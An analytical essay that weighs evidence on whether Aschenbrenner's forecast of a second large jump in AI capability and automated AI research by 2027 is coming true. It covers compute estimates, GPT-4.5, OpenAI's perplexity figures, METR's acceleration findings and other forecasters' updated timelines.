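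OpenAI inadvertently ran a small test of how scarce its compute is in August, when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after finding signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing hardware assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models rose by 17 per cent and absorbed about 85 per cent of the freed hardware. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute limits research more than labour does. But this is only moderately good evidence, because people rarely leave expensive chips idle and the substitute experiments may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced.

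METR's findings at Anthropic count against the sceptics. METR saw no significant limit in the next 12 months from algorithms, data, training compute or, most relevant here, compute for experiments. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. OpenAI's view is closer to the sceptics'. It expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says that compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

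The sceptics' arguments about judgement and compute are stronger together than either is alone, because worse judgement wastes limited compute. Suppose a company has enough compute for 1,000 large experiments a year, and 20 of them produce an important finding when experienced people choose them, but only 10 do when agents choose. Adding more agents wouldn't make up the difference, because compute limits the number of experiments. The company would need twice the compute or better choices. Agents could make up for weaker judgement by trying every idea only where small experiments predict what will happen at full scale, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

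Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to use compute ten times as efficiently, but this depends on their judgement, since careful thought before a run saves compute only if the thinking is good. He may be right, but the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are discouraging. Both agents could check how much of their budget they had used, and their instructions encouraged them to spend it. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their allowance for model use untouched, after abandoning the ambitious directions that might have needed it.

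## Whether the second jump has come, and what produced the gains

Aschenbrenner set a deadline of the end of 2027 for his forecast, and more than three-quarters of the time between GPT-4's release and that date has passed. That is long enough to start checking premise 2, that inputs will grow by as much as they did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and premise 3, that equal growth in inputs brings an equal gain in ability.

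### The orders of magnitude so far

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. Epoch's largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is 25 times as much, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner expected an increase of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which at a steady rate would mean 1.0 to 1.5 by July 2025. So until then, the largest training runs were growing about as fast as he had predicted.

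| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast for GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 3.5 to 4 orders | 2 to 3 orders | 1.4 orders by mid-2025 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 3 orders, probably about 2 | No direct measurement |
| Unhobbling | Large, not counted | Large, not counted | Large, not counted |

Less is known about training compute after Grok 4. The leading companies haven't published figures for their 2026 models, and outside estimates are little better than guesses. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, inferred from prices that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be about five times larger than earlier models. Guesses based on Anthropic's total computing supply put Mythos at around 10²⁷ operations, 1.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which would still be on schedule. But Lifland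 and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, thought in February that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, then a year old. They stressed that they were extremely uncertain.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the gains from algorithms. At the half an order of magnitude a year that Aschenbrenner assumed, they would total about 1.9 orders by the end of 2026. Adding 1.4 to 1.7 orders for computation gives 3.3 to 3.6, which is above the low end of his forecast but about one order short of the smallest figure he gave for the first jump. By his method, the second jump is well under way but probably hasn't finished.

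### Gains that the count leaves out

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation, the main input, to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at most things. OpenAI had put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model and into letting the model reason for longer before answering.

Aschenbrenner's count barely includes test-time compute or reinforcement learning. He treats test-time compute as unhobbling, which he leaves out of his totals. Reinforcement learning uses training compute, but at first so little that it hardly changes the total. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about the same amount to a model's score, as Amodei says it does on many tasks.

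| Units spent on reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Rise in the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.74 |

The three increases bring equal gains, but the first barely raises total training computation, while the last raises it by most of an order of magnitude. A company that begins with very little reinforcement learning can therefore improve its models quickly for a year or two without much larger training runs. That period may already have ended at xAI, which said at Grok 4's launch that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If that is accurate, Grok 4's pretraining used only about 1.1 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4's.

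This makes premise 3 very hard to test. A large gain after a small rise in total compute could mean that the returns to compute are very high, or that something else caused the gain.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the nearest thing to a clean test of pretraining. It had roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, and no training in long reasoning. Including two years of better algorithms, effective compute had grown by perhaps 2 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimates that the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 3.

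GPT-4.5 fell short of people's expectations. Altman warned at the launch that it was a giant, expensive model that would not crush benchmarks. Karpathy found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. He then posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without saying which was which, and most of his readers preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs.

OpenAI's own figures were more favourable to GPT-4.5. On GPQA, the science questions, it scored 71 per cent against 54 for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. On a maths contest for strong high-school students, it scored 37 per cent against 9. Those are real gains from scale, but o3-mini, a small and much cheaper model trained to reason at length, scored 80 and 87 per cent on the same two tests.

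A poll of five prompts on social media is poor evidence, and readers may not be able to tell a good answer from a very good one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4.5 would have become with as much reinforcement learning as GPT-5 had. Still, a defender of premise 3 has to explain why about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 produced an improvement many users barely noticed. The best available answer is that pretraining creates abilities that later training has to bring out.

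### OpenAI's record of its base models

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the prediction error of the company's base models, the versions that come out of pretraining. The error is measured as log-perplexity, the same loss that Barnett and Besiroglu used to build the Direct Approach, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the best models of 2026 are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent on a typical guess, and a model at 0.76 gives it about 47 per cent.

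In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. They found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the progress of the last nine months would have taken more than five years.

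Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's base model predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4's, which was almost three years older. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Most of that rise must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5, the one exception to the flat trend in text prediction, predicted text about as well as GPT-5.5, a far more capable model from 2026.

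This is some of the best evidence yet for Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-4's raw intelligence was mostly there. OpenAI built GPT-5.2 by starting from a base model about as good at prediction as GPT-4's and applying what it had learned in three years about further training. This result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was merely hobbled, since much of that further training was expensive and probably taught the model new things.

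The chart may be misleading for several reasons. OpenAI measured the error on a small set of its own code, and the results may not hold for other text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Zvi doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new method splits a passage into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a model with the same average error per token has a 5 per cent lower total error on the passage. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the chart understates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

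The chart begins with GPT-3.5, so even if it were perfect, it couldn't be used to measure the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and tell whether a second one as large has arrived. It also doesn't mark where the second jump would end. Pachocki expects new abilities when the error reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, a model at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months. He also concedes that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

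### Is the forecast coming true?

Some of Aschenbrenner's readers think the second jump has largely come. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, who lists the 2024 predictions that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget, that software firms would struggle, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. "All this has occurred," Witt writes. The most striking support for the last prediction comes from mathematics. In the autumn of 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpoge, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million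 lines to 76,000.

Two facts are hard to explain if Aschenbrenner's forecast is coming true for the reasons he gave. First, OpenAI's pretraining was flat from 2023 to 2025, while the industry's largest training runs grew on schedule. Second, models reached PhD level early and without becoming automated researchers, though he expected both at the end of the second jump. o1 was already giving expert-level answers to science questions in late 2024, before OpenAI had released a model with much more pretraining than GPT-4. Two years later, a model can help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but agents still can't run an AI research project on their own.

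He could reply that he always expected a long tail of abilities that models would be slow to gain, and that he named test-time compute as a source of gains before o1 existed. Both points are fair, and critics usually give him too little credit for the second. He also guessed that reinforcement learning might teach models to reason for longer.

The reading that fits 2023 to 2025 best is that the forecast is coming true, but mainly for a reason other than the one he stressed. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This reading also explains why skill at exams came before research judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer,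 as it can in contest mathematics and formal proofs but not in a decision about what to study next year.

Aschenbrenner based his date for automated AI researchers on a trend in effective compute. If most of the progress came from the category he couldn't quantify, then even if an automated researcher appeared on time, his forecast would have been right partly by luck, and the trend would be a poor guide to later years.

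Developments in 2026 count against this reading. OpenAI's base models improved much faster than in the previous three years, and Mythos, apparently a much larger model, was clearly more capable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare confirmation from a closed company that pretraining still improves models. Someone who had dismissed pretraining as a source of gains in 2025 would have been wrong within a year. Perhaps companies made quick progress with reasoning, used up the easiest gains, and returned to pretraining with better methods and more chips.

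Waiting for the December 2027 deadline may not make the answer much clearer, although the window has a year left and the count is still short of the first jump. If an automated researcher arrives by then, the conclusion will have been right, but that won't confirm that compute was the cause. If none arrives after another full jump in effective compute, premise 4 will have failed, but outsiders would need the companies' training figures to know that the jump was complete. If the companies slow down on purpose, as Amodei has urged, a missed deadline will show very little about the argument. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of prediction error that they won't pass until they can monitor their models better, which would delay the models that could test the forecast.

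Judging whether the second jump has come now requires more disclosure from AI companies. Microsoft has followed OpenAI in publishing a score. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies split text into tokens the same way.

### When AI helps to build the next model

Progress has sped up before the arrival of an automated researcher. METR found Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate and credited most of the difference to AI that still works mainly as an assistant. This differs from Aschenbrenner's account, in which inputs grow, an automated researcher appears, and that researcher then speeds up progress.

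This complicates the argument, because better algorithms are one of the two things he counts as effective compute, and AI now helps to find them. Part of the second jump therefore already comes from the automation of research that the jump was supposed to produce. If effective compute reaches 5 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 by the end of 2027 and an automated researcher exists, a defender could correctly say that the jump produced the researcher, and a critic could correctly say that an unfinished version of the researcher produced the last part of the jump.

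AI's contribution differs by company, or at least companies describe it differently. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes its steep gains in pretraining mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, though AI helped meaningfully in designing its newest models. Pachocki thinks automation's share could grow quickly. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so a model good enough to spot them might produce a rapid series of advances "as soon as 2027", much as mathematical results began to come rapidly once OpenAI had a model at about 0.76.

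METR's figure of 1.9 depends on which models one counts, and it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi observes that with only the public models, one could see a single step up at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

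### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's letter to investors, dated 24 November, is more aggressive than his essay. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* on the Chinese site Tencent News, reports that he expects 2027 to bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. He estimates that algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. These estimates are consistent if algorithms and computation each supply half of the progress, as they roughly did in his 2024 forecast, since doubling the algorithmic half gives 1.5 times the overall pace and tripling it gives 2 times. The pace would have to rise by another 50 to 100 per cent to fit three years of progress into one.

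His evidence is mostly about use. He writes that Anthropic's agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and that token use by staff at the leading companies doubles about every month. These figures measure how much researchers delegate, not how good the results are. Anthropic is also his fund's largest private holding, and he thinks its annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, about fifteen times the present figure, according to the Hindustan Times column. His fund stands to gain if his forecast is right, which is a reason to give his confidence less weight than his data.

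The AI Futures Project moved even further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its researchers and keep the AI than have the best human team in the world without any. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They reached their new dates in several ways:

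| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

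None of these methods relies on the school-age comparison or on the assumption that a jump of a certain size leads to a certain level of capability. The project supports Aschenbrenner's date without using his argument for it.

But the rows are much less independent than they look. They rely heavily on data from one company, and METR's report influenced the authors more than anything else. They take it to imply that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times, and in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that at less than 4 per cent. If someone put the total speed-up at 1.4 times and still credited AI with 80 per cent of the increase, AI's share would be a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected for the year, and it would hardly be a reason to move a forecast by three years. METR itself cautions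 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

The full model has a further weakness. In a typical run, AI already had the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. That is an inference from the speed-up, and the few direct tests of judgement suggest otherwise. The modellers say they could not settle why their earlier model had been so wrong. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo had found progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months later the project put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of that scenario. Both estimates may have been reasonable at the time, but a forecast that changed so much in nine months can change back.

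According to Zvi's summary of three days of lectures and an interview with Patel, Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, predicted very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Zvi's own forecast is milder. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people are treating a real possibility as the baseline. He also thinks that many of those who changed their minds after METR's report were catching up with what the companies had been saying for months.

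Naam makes the most specific case among the sceptics, arguing that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening every month. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data. The forecasts for 2027 rest mostly on Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. In early November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report analysing the company's own pace, which could show whether the same gap exists there.
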